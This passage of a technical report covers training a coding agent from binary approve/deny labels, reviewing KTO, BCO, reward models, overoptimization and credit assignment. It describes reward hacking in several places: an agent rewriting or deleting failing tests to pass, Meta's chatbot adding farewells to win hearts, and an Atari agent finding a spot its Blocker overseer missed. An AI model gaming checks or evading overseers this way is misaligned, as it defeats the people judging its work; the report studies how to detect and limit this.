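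The flattening makes KTO suitable for stored data. Once training has made a denied run much less probable, v is close to its maximum and KTO does little to lower the probability further, whereas plain policy gradient would keep lowering it. The curve is also flat near its minimum, so examples that strongly contradict what the model has learned have little effect on training. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this helps when such examples are mislabelled, but can leave the model undertrained when they are correctly labelled but difficult.

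For long agent runs, the curve may flatten too soon because r adds up changes over every token the agent wrote. In a run of 10,000 tokens, an average increase of 0.3% in each token's probability makes r about 30. At a common setting of β = 0.1, and with z₀ near zero, the pressure on that run would fall to about 18% of its initial strength. The Qwen developers have instead applied KTO to shorter spans within a run.

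The reference point z₀ measures how far the model has moved overall. In theory it is the KL divergence, the average of r over outputs from the current model. Because generating new outputs is slow, KTO estimates z₀ by pairing each task with an output from a different task in the same batch, averaging r over these mismatched pairs and replacing any negative result with zero. If training simply made every output more probable, z₀ would rise too and the loss wouldn't improve, so the model has to learn what distinguishes an approved output from others. Removing z₀ lowered accuracy on the GSM8K math problems by 4 percentage points.

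### Weights for unequal numbers of labels

λ_D and λ_U set the weight of each approval and each denial, respectively. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making the total weight of the approvals between 1 and 1.5 times that of the denials. The current guide to Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, a widely used implementation, recommends a narrower range of 1 to 1.33. With 300 approvals and 200 denials, the company would leave λ_D at 1 and set λ_U between about 1.13 and 1.5. At 1.5, the two totals are equal, and the weights have the same 2:3 ratio as the 0.4 and 0.6 that policy gradient gets from its average baseline.

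With 485 approvals and 15 denials, λ_U would have to be between about 24 and 32. Almost half of the initial training signal would then come from the 15 denied runs, and one careless denial would count as much as at least 24 approvals. The recommended range also reflects benchmarks where producing good answers matters more than avoiding bad ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving denials more total weight than approvals when avoiding harm is the priority, which might suit an agent that can delete files.

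The company would also have to choose how strongly to train. With the batch size of 32 used in the KTO paper, 500 labels provide only about 16 updates per pass through the data. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and the paper recommends starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶. At the default β of 0.1, Hugging Face advises most users not to exceed 10⁻⁶, and to make more passes over a small dataset instead of raising the rate. These recommendations differ fivefold, so the company should probably test several settings.

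### Comparisons with DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), a popular method that trains on pairs of outputs for the same task. DPO uses the same r but increases the gap in r between the preferred output and the rejected one. They trained seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters on public preference data and had GPT-4 judge the results. KTO matched or beat DPO at every size. Without supervised fine-tuning first, KTO was significantly better on the Llama models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, while there was no significant difference on the smaller Pythia models.

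To run this comparison, the researchers split each preference into one desirable and one undesirable output, so KTO received two labels for every comparison given to DPO. In a further test, they kept only one output per prompt. On GSM8K, the starting model scored 39.0%, DPO 40.0%, KTO with all outputs 53.5%, and KTO with one output per prompt 50.0%.

They repeated this on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. Using only one output per prompt cut KTO's training data by 72%, yet GPT-4 preferred KTO's answers to the human-approved ones 63.1% of the time, against 60.0% for DPO. The error margins are 3.6 and 3.7 points, so this result shows that KTO did about as well as DPO with less data, but not that it did better.

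Another test removed 90% of the desirable outputs, which left one for every ten undesirable ones. With λ_D raised to 13.33, a Llama model with 7 billion parameters still did better than one trained with DPO on the full data. This is encouraging for developers with few approvals, but deployed agents often have too few denials instead. Hugging Face reports that some users have trained successfully on only approved or only rejected outputs, and advises a cautious learning rate when every example is a rejection.

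In these experiments, an output counted as desirable because a person or another model had preferred it to an alternative. None of them used verdicts that people gave on single outputs, and a person who prefers one output to another might still not approve it.

### When approvals and denials come from different tasks

Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), a close relative of KTO, addresses the problem that approvals and denials in real feedback can come from different types of task. For example, if an agent is good at documentation and bad at performance improvements, most approvals will be on documentation tasks and most denials on performance tasks. A model can then learn to associate denial with the type of task instead of with what the agent did.

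Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat training as a classification problem in which r, now multiplied by β, should be high for approved outputs and low for denied ones. The loss is −log σ(r − δ) for an approval and −log σ(δ − r) for a denial, where the threshold δ is halfway between the average r of the approved outputs and that of the denied ones. They prove that this loss is always larger than the DPO loss on the corresponding pairs, so making it small also makes the DPO loss small, without anyone having to collect pairs.

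BCO then trains a small classifier to estimate the chance of approval from the task alone, and multiplies each denial's loss by the odds of approval. In the earlier example, reviewers approve 90% of the documentation changes and 30% of the performance improvements. The 250 documentation tasks therefore have 225 approvals and 25 denials, and the 250 performance tasks have 75 approvals and 175 denials. BCO gives each documentation denial a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9 and each performance denial a weight of 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43. The weighted denials then total 225 for documentation and 75 for performance, which matches the number of approvals for each.

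In one experiment, Jung and colleagues drew most of the approvals from one type of task and most of the denials from another. When only a quarter of the data came from prompts with both kinds of label, KTO and BCO without the weights both left the model worse than before training on the type of task that supplied most of the denials, but the full BCO method improved the model.

They also simulated user feedback by counting a top helpfulness score as a thumbs-up and any lower score as a thumbs-down. KTO failed to improve StableLM, a small model with 1.6 billion parameters, on two of the three datasets labeled this way. On the third, adding both the threshold and the weights to a plain classifier raised the model's win rate against GPT-3.5 from 12.2% to 16.2%.

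The two papers disagree on which loss is best. Ethayarajh and colleagues tried a version of KTO with −log σ, the curve BCO uses, and it scored 11 points lower on GSM8K. But they kept KTO's own reference point and used balanced preference data. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) treats KTO and BCO as the two representative methods for binary feedback, and proposes a correction for the bias caused by estimating a reference point from a small batch.

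### Later results on stored and real feedback

KTO's results with real users have been less consistent. In the shape game, it did worse than both filtered fine-tuning and policy gradient, and one version began producing invalid commands such as "Deselect select". The comparison wasn't entirely even, because the researchers retrained the other systems from scratch in each round but kept training the same KTO model. They did this because it had worked better in pilot studies, but they suspect that the repeated training caused the failure.

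In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used KTO to train two chatbots, Vicuna and Mistral, on positive and negative user reactions from two sets of public chat logs. On WildBench, a set of difficult questions from real users, Vicuna's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with the first set of logs and to 24.3 with the second. Mistral's score started at −19.0, hardly changed with the first set and rose to 11.7 with the second.

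Poor labels are one likely reason. A language model searched the logs and classified messages as positive, negative or no feedback, but its labels matched those of human annotators on only 55% of messages. In one set of logs, much of the praise came from users who had persuaded a chatbot to break its rules. Training on such praise would teach a model to break its rules too.

Most of the logged answers also came from other models, and the source of the runs affects training results. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) compared training on fresh outputs with training on stored outputs from different models, using the same prompts and labels from a reward model. Fresh outputs gave a win rate 1.3 to 1.6 times as high for DPO, KTO and GRPO. The researchers closed this gap by regularly updating the reference model, which KTO normally leaves frozen, and by limiting how far any single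 token's probability ratio could affect the loss.

These changes worked only if the stored outputs were already reasonably probable under the original model. The quarter of the data with the lowest probability under that model gave significantly worse results. The company's 500 runs are well suited to this because they came from an earlier version of its own agent. Runs from a different agent would probably be less useful, even with equally careful labels.

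### KTO on a computer-use agent

Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) ran the published test closest to the company's situation. In *STEVE*, they used KTO to train an agent that operates Windows through the mouse and keyboard. The agent attempted tasks from a set of over 4,000 written by a language model, and the researchers gradually increased the training data to 4,820 runs. At about seven steps per task on average, that could be more than 30,000 labelled actions.

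GPT-4o, not a person, supplied those labels by comparing the screen before and after each action and judging whether the action had helped. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, people agreed with 92.3% of its approvals in the first seven steps of a run. GPT-4o's judgements became less accurate later in a run, where the value of an action depends more on what came before. *STEVE* is therefore evidence about learning from binary labels on actions, but not about how well people provide them.

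On WinAgentArena, a benchmark of 154 Windows tasks, the KTO agent completed 14.2% (about 22 tasks), while an agent trained to imitate only the approved actions completed 7.1% (about 11). The researchers trained the KTO agent over several rounds of newly collected runs, which may account for part of the difference. In a separate comparison on 15,000 actions, imitation reduced the agent's accuracy at locating small buttons and other items on the screen by 6.1 percentage points, while KTO reduced it by 2.0. Lu and colleagues suggest that the agent learned from failed clicks to aim more precisely.

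In the shape game, by contrast, ignoring negative feedback worked best. A failed click may be more informative than a wrong selection of shapes because the correct target is often near the click. The number and quality of labels also differed, so neither study is enough to decide which method the company should use.

The company can train one copy of its agent with filtered fine-tuning and another with KTO on the same 500 labels, then have engineers judge new runs from both without knowing which copy produced each run. If approval rates differ greatly between types of task, BCO is also worth trying.

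| Method | What it needs | What it does with a denial | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning | A stored set with enough approved runs | Discards the run | Changes little when nearly everything is approved, and reinforces faults that reviewers overlook |
| Policy gradient | A steady supply of labels on runs from the current model | Makes the run less probable | Can become unstable when denials come from old runs |
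| Group comparison (GRPO) | Several labelled runs of each task | Scores the run below the group's average | Learns nothing from unanimous groups or from one run per task |
| KTO | A stored set, preferably with both verdicts, and a reference model | Makes the run less probable, with pressure that fades | Can depend heavily on a few denials, and can confuse hard tasks with bad behaviour |
| BCO | The same as KTO, plus a classifier that predicts approval from the task | Weights the denial by the task's odds of approval | Depends on the classifier, and can't correct for types of task that always get the same verdict |

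## Training a model to predict approval

The company can train a second model, usually called a reward model, to predict its engineers' verdicts. The agent can then train on the reward model's scores for new runs, without engineers having to review each one.

The predictor is often a language model with a changed final layer, so that it reads a run and outputs one number p, its estimate of the chance of a yes. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

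L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

averaged over the labelled runs, where y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial. If the engineers approved a run to which the predictor gives 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If it gives that run 0.1, the loss is 2.30. Among runs that the predictor can't tell apart, the loss is lowest when p equals the share that the engineers approved.

A predictor trained on the company's labels might distinguish runs only by whether the agent rewrote the test or repaired the program. It would then give every rewrite a score of 0.20 (30 approvals in 150 runs) and every repair 0.77 (270 in 350). An agent trained on these scores would score highest by repairing the program every time, because the 30 overlooked rewrites raise the score for rewriting only a little.

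The predictor also makes group comparison possible. The company could generate eight attempts at each of its 500 tasks, repeat this ten times during training, and score all 40,000 runs automatically. Reviewing them by hand at seven minutes each would take about 4,700 hours, compared with 58 hours for the original 500. Because the scores are fractions, attempts within a group also rarely tie. But the 40,000 scores contain no more information about what the engineers want than the 500 labels did. The method works only if the predictor generalises correctly from those labels, helped by what it learned about code in pretraining.

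### Early results with short video clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this approach to train agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without access to the score. People watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, which took them three to five seconds. The predictor gave each moment a reward, and the rewards in a clip added up to a total R. The predicted chance that a person would prefer clip A to clip B was

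P = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

The researchers trained the predictor with the same cross-entropy loss, using the label "A is better" in place of "approved". The agent kept training on the predicted rewards while people compared more clips.

Agents trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as agents trained on the true reward. On Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons matched ordinary reinforcement learning on some games but failed to get past the first level of Q*bert. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, for which no reward existed, with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Overall, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

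Some runs can be labeled without a person. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, collected 50,000 steps from simulated robots that moved at random, and gave every step the lowest possible reward. Starting the predictor's training with these steps significantly improved learning in 23 of 36 experiments and significantly harmed it in none. In a separate test, as few as 60 numerical ratings were enough for an agent to match the final performance of one trained on the true reward. A program with access to the true reward supplied those ratings, so people might need to give more. The company could similarly label runs as denied automatically when their code doesn't compile, although these labels would teach the predictor little about runs that are hard to judge.

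### Meta's Love reactions

Meta has tried an approval predictor on real users of its chatbot, Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained it on "Love" reactions, the hearts users can attach to replies. They chose this signal partly because users who gave hearts were more likely to be active a week later. Thumbs-up ratings were less strongly linked to later activity.

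About 0.1% of replies receive a heart, so a million random examples would contain about 1,000 hearts. The researchers built a set of one million examples in which 10% had hearts. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the reply and whether it received a heart. A reply without a heart counted as a negative, although in most cases the user had probably just not reacted. The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to predict whether a reply received a heart.

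Adding extra hearts inflates the scores. Raising their share from 0.1% to 10% multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111, so a score of 50% corresponds to a real chance of about 0.9%. The scores stay in the same order, so they can still be used to choose the better of two replies. But a company that oversamples its rare denials would have to correct for this distortion before reading a score as a probability of approval.

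To test the predictor, Han and colleagues gave the same 10,000 prompts to ten versions of the chatbot and averaged the predictor's scores for each version's replies. These averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions when real users tried the versions. None of the ten had been trained directly on the predictor's scores.

The researchers then used the predictor to train a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Two other predictors, based on comparisons by expert annotators, scored helpfulness and safety. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies and learned from the one with the highest score. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on Love varied. In the live test, each version answered at least one million prompts.

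| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The increases are relative to a very low rate, so a 28% rise means 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The smaller rise is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. Safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions. The paper's summary describes the 28% increase as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in helpfulness.

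The trained models became more cheerful and ended conversations more often. Users tended to give hearts at the end of a chat, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the higher weight on Love began adding farewells such as "bye, sending love!" and sometimes answered gibberish with repeated goodbyes. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues saw reward hacking (raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure) only in the version with the higher weight, but the other version's use of "bye" also nearly tripled.

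The predictor did predict hearts, since real users gave more of them, but hearts mostly measure warmth. The predictor was poor at distinguishing accurate replies from inaccurate ones, and it sometimes gave correct refusals low scores. Filtering the training data for such cases barely helped, so the researchers relied on the safety predictor to compensate.

### Success labels for robots

In many robot tasks, a single picture shows whether the robot has succeeded, so labels are quick to collect. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system for training robot arms on tasks such as inserting a memory card into a motherboard. For each task, an operator steers the robot for about five minutes to collect roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier trained on these examples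 is usually more than 95% accurate, compared with 83% for always answering "failure" on data with this mix. During the robot's training, the classifier processes the camera images and gives a reward only when it detects success.

The robots reached a 100% success rate on every task, in most cases after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Robots that only imitated people, using the same amount of human data, averaged 49.7%. Besides the classifier, the robots had help from an operator, who provided 20 to 30 demonstrations of most tasks and took over when the robot made mistakes. The 1,200 examples came from the equivalent of only about ten short runs. A single snapshot of a coding agent's run would rarely be enough for the engineers to decide whether to approve it.

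The robotics company Physical Intelligence labels each whole run as a success or failure. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a model on these labels to estimate, at any moment in a run, how many steps remain until success, counting failed runs as very long. They used the estimates to mark each action as better or worse than expected. They then trained the robot's policy on all the actions, with the mark as an extra input, and always gave it the "better" mark when the robot was working. This let the policy learn from failed runs without having to lower the probability of any action.

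For folding T-shirts and shorts, the researchers collected 300 runs in each of two rounds. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and the number of items folded per hour had risen by 50% after the second. Assembling boxes took more data, with 600 unassisted runs and 360 with human corrections in each round. Output fell after the first round but was double its original level after the second.

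A third experiment resembles the company's problem with rewritten tests. The robot often folded a shirt with the collar facing down, and two rounds of 600 runs raised its success rate to 97% without any corrections or new demonstrations. But every run used the same orange T-shirt, laid flat in the same position, while the company's tasks all differ. The robot's policy had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

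### Imitating a person who blocks dangerous actions

A predictor trained on action labels can also decide which actions to allow. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent learn Atari games for about 4.5 hours and block any action about to cause a "catastrophe". In Pong, the agent couldn't move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. Each decision to block or allow became a label, much like the answer to a permission prompt. The researchers trained a classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate these decisions and then replaced the person with it. They set it to block in doubtful cases, and the agent lost reward whenever an action was blocked.

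The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Pong, it had learned from just 120 examples of catastrophic actions, and it stopped even an agent previously trained to seek out the forbidden zone. Agents that lost reward for catastrophes but were not blocked never stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because the agent periodically forgot what it had learned. A company that trains its agent not to delete files may therefore still need something that checks each deletion.

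The Blocker was less successful in Road Runner, where dying counted as a catastrophe. The agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating an easy level. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner, where the Blocker apparently failed to detect the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels and then retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent without oversight.

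Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human time a Blocker needs:

time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of catastrophes took about 4.4 hours of labelling, at 0.8 seconds per observation and 166 observations per catastrophe. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe, and collecting the same number of examples would have taken about 110 days. Training a predictor to recognise bad behaviour therefore takes more labelling as the agent improves. The company would need about 300 reviews to collect 120 denials at its current approval rate, but 4,000 if reviewers approved 97% of runs.

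Recent robot research gives the automatic overseer a larger role. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second agent decides when to take over from the robot, what to do while in control and when to hand control back. A person remains available to step in if that agent fails.

### Why predictors fail as the agent changes

A predictor is most reliable on runs like the ones people labelled, but training the agent on the predictor's scores changes which runs the agent produces. Suppose none of the company's 500 runs deleted a failing test. A predictor that had learned to spot rewritten tests might still give a high score to a run that deleted one, because all the remaining tests pass. The company wouldn't see this error when checking the predictor on other runs from the original agent. But once the agent started training on the scores, it would be rewarded each time it happened to delete a test, so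 it would delete tests more often. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a predictor had learned to give high scores to replies that contained apologies.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers and trained smaller predictors on up to 90,000 of its comparisons. They then optimized answers for high scores from a small predictor and checked how the large model scored those answers. They optimized with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

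In both cases, true quality first rose and then fell, even as the predictor's scores kept improving. The researchers fitted these curves:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in true quality and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the answers have moved from those of the starting model. The constant α describes the initial improvement, and β describes how quickly the predictor's errors undo it. For best-of-n, quality is highest at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the gain is zero. The researchers fitted this formula on values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

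Gao and colleagues distinguish several causes, two of which explain most of the pattern. The first is noise in the predictor's scores. The run with the highest score is often one that the predictor has scored too high, and if the predictor's errors vary as much as true quality does, only half of the apparent gain is real. In their simple model, this noise makes the gain smaller but can't make quality fall. They attribute the fall mainly to the second cause, answers unlike any in the training data. For instance, if longer answers were better in every labelled example, the predictor may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra words stop helping.

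With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the predictors were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Collecting four times as much data improved them, but training four times on the same data didn't. The company's 500 labels would be well below 2,000. However, these predictors were GPT-3 models judging answers to a broad range of instructions. The simulated robots and HIL-SERL needed fewer labels because each predictor covered only one task.

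Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the number of labels. They found that it grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The smaller of the two quantities limits the gain. In experiments with newer models, a curve based on √log M fitted the best results closely from 600 comparisons to 300,000. It fitted almost as well when noise had reversed about a third of the labels.

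Extra labels therefore bring rapidly diminishing returns. Going from 500 comparisons to 5,000 raises √log M by only 17%, although the actual percentage would differ because the fitted curves also include a constant. The formula also implies that K should grow with log M. For best-of-n, ten times as many labels justify choosing from roughly ten times as many candidates. A developer who uses fewer candidates than that loses some of the benefit of the labels, while using more risks selecting for the predictor's mistakes.

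Both studies used a larger model in place of people, so neither measures the kind of failure Meta saw, where the labels rewarded the wrong thing. Training directly on labels doesn't avoid over-optimization either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall without a separate predictor.

### Limiting how far the agent moves

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score when the agent moves away from its starting model:

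reward = score − λ log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The logarithm is the same quantity r that KTO uses, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.1 and a run has become ten times as probable as under the starting model, the penalty is 0.23, so the run is worth reinforcing only if its score makes up for that. In the earlier example of a 10,000-token run, r was about 30, so the same λ would give a penalty of 3. The score can't be higher than 1, so the company would need a much smaller λ for runs that long.

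The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats limits on how far a model drifts from its starting point as a central defence. But Gao and colleagues found that penalising drift worked no better than stopping training early. True quality depended only on how far the model had drifted, although they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Meta also penalised drift, and its model still learned to say goodbye.

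Whether it uses a penalty or stops training early, the company needs to know when quality starts to fall, and it can't tell this from the predictor's scores. It could save several versions of the agent during training and have engineers review a sample of runs from each without knowing which version produced them. If the scores keep rising but the engineers' approval rate doesn't, the company should go back to an earlier version.

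Another option is to train several predictors and give less reward to runs on which they disagree. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways of estimating a predictor's uncertainty, describes this use. It also suggests that most earlier work would have benefited from starting with a model already tuned to predict rewards. This may help a company with only 500 labels, since such a model has already learned something from other people's data about judging answers.

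### Collecting fresh labels

If people label some of the agent's new runs during training, the predictor can learn about behaviour that didn't exist when training began. Christiano and colleagues tested the alternative, collecting all their comparisons at the start. In Pong, the predictor sometimes learned only part of what mattered from these early clips, so the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

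Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of repeated labelling from their formula for reinforcement learning. If the agent covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new predictor for each, true quality rises by an additional

βd log k

Four rounds would therefore add twice as much benefit as two, and sixteen would double it again. The estimate assumes that every new predictor is as good as the first. A company that divided 500 labels into five rounds of 100 couldn't rely on that assumption, although it could train each predictor on all the labels collected so far.

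After each round, Physical Intelligence similarly returns to the original pretrained versions of the robot's policy and the model that estimates progress, and retrains both on all the data for the task. Amin and colleagues found that this helped avoid drift over several rounds.

Some newer methods update the predictor while the agent is training, without waiting for new human labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* gives the predictor access to the agent's internal activity, which looked different when the agent was exploiting the reward. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) improves the predictor using the agent's latest outputs. These methods may help the predictor keep up with the agent, but they can't reveal whether people would approve of new behavior that they have never judged.

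### Choosing which runs to label

Reviewers can label only a few of the new runs, so the company should choose the ones most likely to improve the predictor. A common rule is to label the cases the predictor is least certain about. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this rule to single actions after each run, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) asks people to compare answers that the predictor rates almost equally. With binary labels, the least certain cases are runs with scores near 50%.

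However, an average score of 50% can have two causes. If five predictors trained on different samples of the labels all give a run 50%, the engineers may be inconsistent about runs of that kind, and another verdict won't help much. If some predictors give it 10% and others 90%, the existing labels haven't determined the answer, and a new one would be much more useful. Disagreement between predictors is therefore a better guide than the average score to which runs to label next.

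Christiano and colleagues chose the comparisons on which their three predictors disagreed most, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) adds a second condition: the uncertain steps must also lie on a path to situations the predictor currently values highly. In its navigation example, this led to a better route with fewer labels. The second condition makes sense because training will reinforce runs the predictor overrates, while scoring errors do little harm on runs the agent has no reason to produce.

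The possible savings in human work are largest when bad behaviour is rare. Saunders and colleagues estimate that showing a person one catastrophe in every 166 observations, instead of one in 100,000, reduces the work about 600-fold, from 110 days to 4.4 hours. But they point out that the rule for choosing what to show must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, which is difficult for a rule based on past examples.

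If the company can get 100 more reviews, it could use 70 on high-scoring runs on which its predictors disagree and 30 on runs chosen at random. It needs the random ones because the approval rate among runs chosen for their difficulty doesn't show how well the agent is doing overall. The 30 random runs would measure the overall approval rate only to within about 18 percentage points.

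## One label for many steps

In one run, the company's agent takes 50 steps, which include reading files, editing the program and running the tests. At step 37, it rewrites a failing test to make it pass. An engineer notices the rewrite and denies the run. All 50 steps now share one "deny" label, although the engineer objected to only one of them. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps led to a run's label.

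Policy gradient makes no attempt to solve it. The logarithm of a run's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its actions, so the update is

(r − b) Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

and every action gets the same weight. With the company's baseline of 0.6, the denial gives each of the 50 steps a weight of −0.6. Training pushes against opening the right file as hard as it pushes against rewriting the test.

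Most of these errors cancel out over many runs. If opening the file doesn't affect the verdict, it gets +0.4 in the 60% of runs that engineers approve and −0.6 in the 40% they deny, which averages to zero. Rewriting the test happens mostly in denied runs, so its average stays negative. Run labels can therefore teach an agent about single steps, but only through comparisons across many runs, because the other steps add noise when there are few.

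The noise grows with the length of the run. As a simplified case, suppose every step in a 50-step run pushes the weights equally hard, and only the push against rewriting the test has the same direction in every run. The random pushes from the other 49 steps add up like a random walk, to about √49 = 7 times the useful push. Averaging over n runs that contain a rewrite divides this noise by √n, so the useful push equals the noise after 49 such runs and is twice as large after 196. With 200 steps per run, these figures rise to 199 and 796. Real steps aren't independent, so the figures are only a rough guide. If the engineer's no had applied to step 37 alone, the other steps would have added no noise.

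*Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (Luan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in coding agents that take from 10 to more than 200 turns per task. At each turn, a learner chooses one of K ways to steer the model's internal activity, but it receives only the total reward at the end of the task. One remedy is to keep the same setting for the whole task, so that the total reward can be attributed to it. The regret, meaning the total shortfall compared with the best fixed setting, is then at most about √(K log K · ΣL²), where L is the number of turns in each task. For a fixed total number of turns, making tasks four times as long doubles this bound. Luan and colleagues improve on it by predicting the reward for each turn in advance and using the final result to correct the predictions. The regret shrinks as the predictions improve. Their method beat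 fixed settings and a simple adaptive one on two coding benchmarks.

### What run labels can teach in theory

The problem is easiest when the reviewer gives each run a numerical score that is the sum of hidden scores for its steps. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, point out that the record shows which steps the agent took, so each run gives one equation relating the step scores to the total. Suppose reading a file and repairing the program scores 3, reading a file and rewriting the test scores −1, and making two repairs scores 4. A repair is then worth 2, reading a file 1 and rewriting the test −2. When the scores are noisy, the learner uses least squares to estimate the step scores.

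Efroni and colleagues prove that algorithms built on this estimate have regret that grows with the square root of the number of runs and only polynomially with the length of each run. They warn that plain policy gradient, which doesn't estimate the value of each step, can need exponentially more runs as runs get longer if the agent rarely finds good behaviour by chance.

An approve-or-deny label isn't a sum, however. Forty-nine useful steps don't make up for one deleted database. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, study a learner that receives one yes or no per run, with probability

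P(yes | run) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·φ))

Here φ is a list of d features of the run, such as whether the agent rewrote a test, and w is a list of their unknown weights. To compute w·φ, we multiply each feature by its weight and add the results, so one strongly negative weight can outweigh everything else. Chatterji and colleagues assume that the learner knows the features, that the vector φ has length at most 1 and the vector w has length at most B, and that there are finitely many situations and actions.

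After each run, their algorithm fits w to all the verdicts so far. It then chooses the policy with the highest estimated chance of approval, after adding a bonus for features and actions it has rarely tried. Regret here is the expected number of approvals lost, over N runs, compared with using the best policy from the start. With high probability it is at most

Õ([T√((T + S)SA) + T² + √(κd)(d³ + B^(3/2))]√N + (T + S)TSA)

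where T is the number of steps in a run, S the number of situations and A the number of actions. The symbol Õ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. The number κ is large when some verdicts are almost certain. It is never below 4, and it is at least 101 if reviewers approve some kind of run 99% of the time.

The main term grows with √N, so the average loss per run shrinks as runs accumulate. Halving it takes about four times as many runs. The run length T appears only in powers such as T², so under these assumptions a single label at the end doesn't make learning exponentially harder. When the learner sees a reward after every step, the best achievable regret is smaller, about √(TSAN).

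A company can't use the bound to estimate how many labels it needs. An agent can lose at most one approval per run, so a bound above N is uninformative over N runs. With ten features and κ at its minimum, the term containing d³ stays above N until about 40 million runs, even without the missing constants. The algorithm may also be impractical to compute. Chatterji and colleagues give a practical version, but it requires further assumptions and learns more slowly.

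Under this model, the best next action can depend on everything the agent has done so far. The curve bends upwards where approval is unlikely and downwards where it is likely. An agent that is unlikely to be approved can therefore gain by taking risks, while one that is likely to be approved should avoid them. A company that trains on run labels might not want its agent to learn to take risks when approval is unlikely.

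### When a run label is as good as step labels

Two papers from 2025 compare the two kinds of label directly. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a fixed set of n runs with a total score for each. They estimate the value of every step by least squares and prove that the error in predicting a new policy's total reward is at most about

T^(3/2) √(C log(M/δ) / n)

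where M is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The number C measures how well the data covers what the new policy does. If the new policy deletes a file in 20% of runs and the old agent did so in 1%, C is at least 20. Step labels also require good coverage, so Jia and colleagues conclude that run labels are statistically no harder to learn from, apart from powers of T. Those powers can still be expensive. For the same guarantee, runs of 50 steps could need 125 times as many labels as runs of 10.

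Covering single steps is a much weaker requirement than covering whole runs. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take the right action at each of 50 steps, a run with all 50 right actions becomes 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) times as likely. Jia and colleagues avoid this factor because different runs pass through the same situations. An estimate might overrate the first half of a run, underrate the second half by the same amount, and still get the total right. But other runs combine the same first half with different second halves, and their totals reveal the error.

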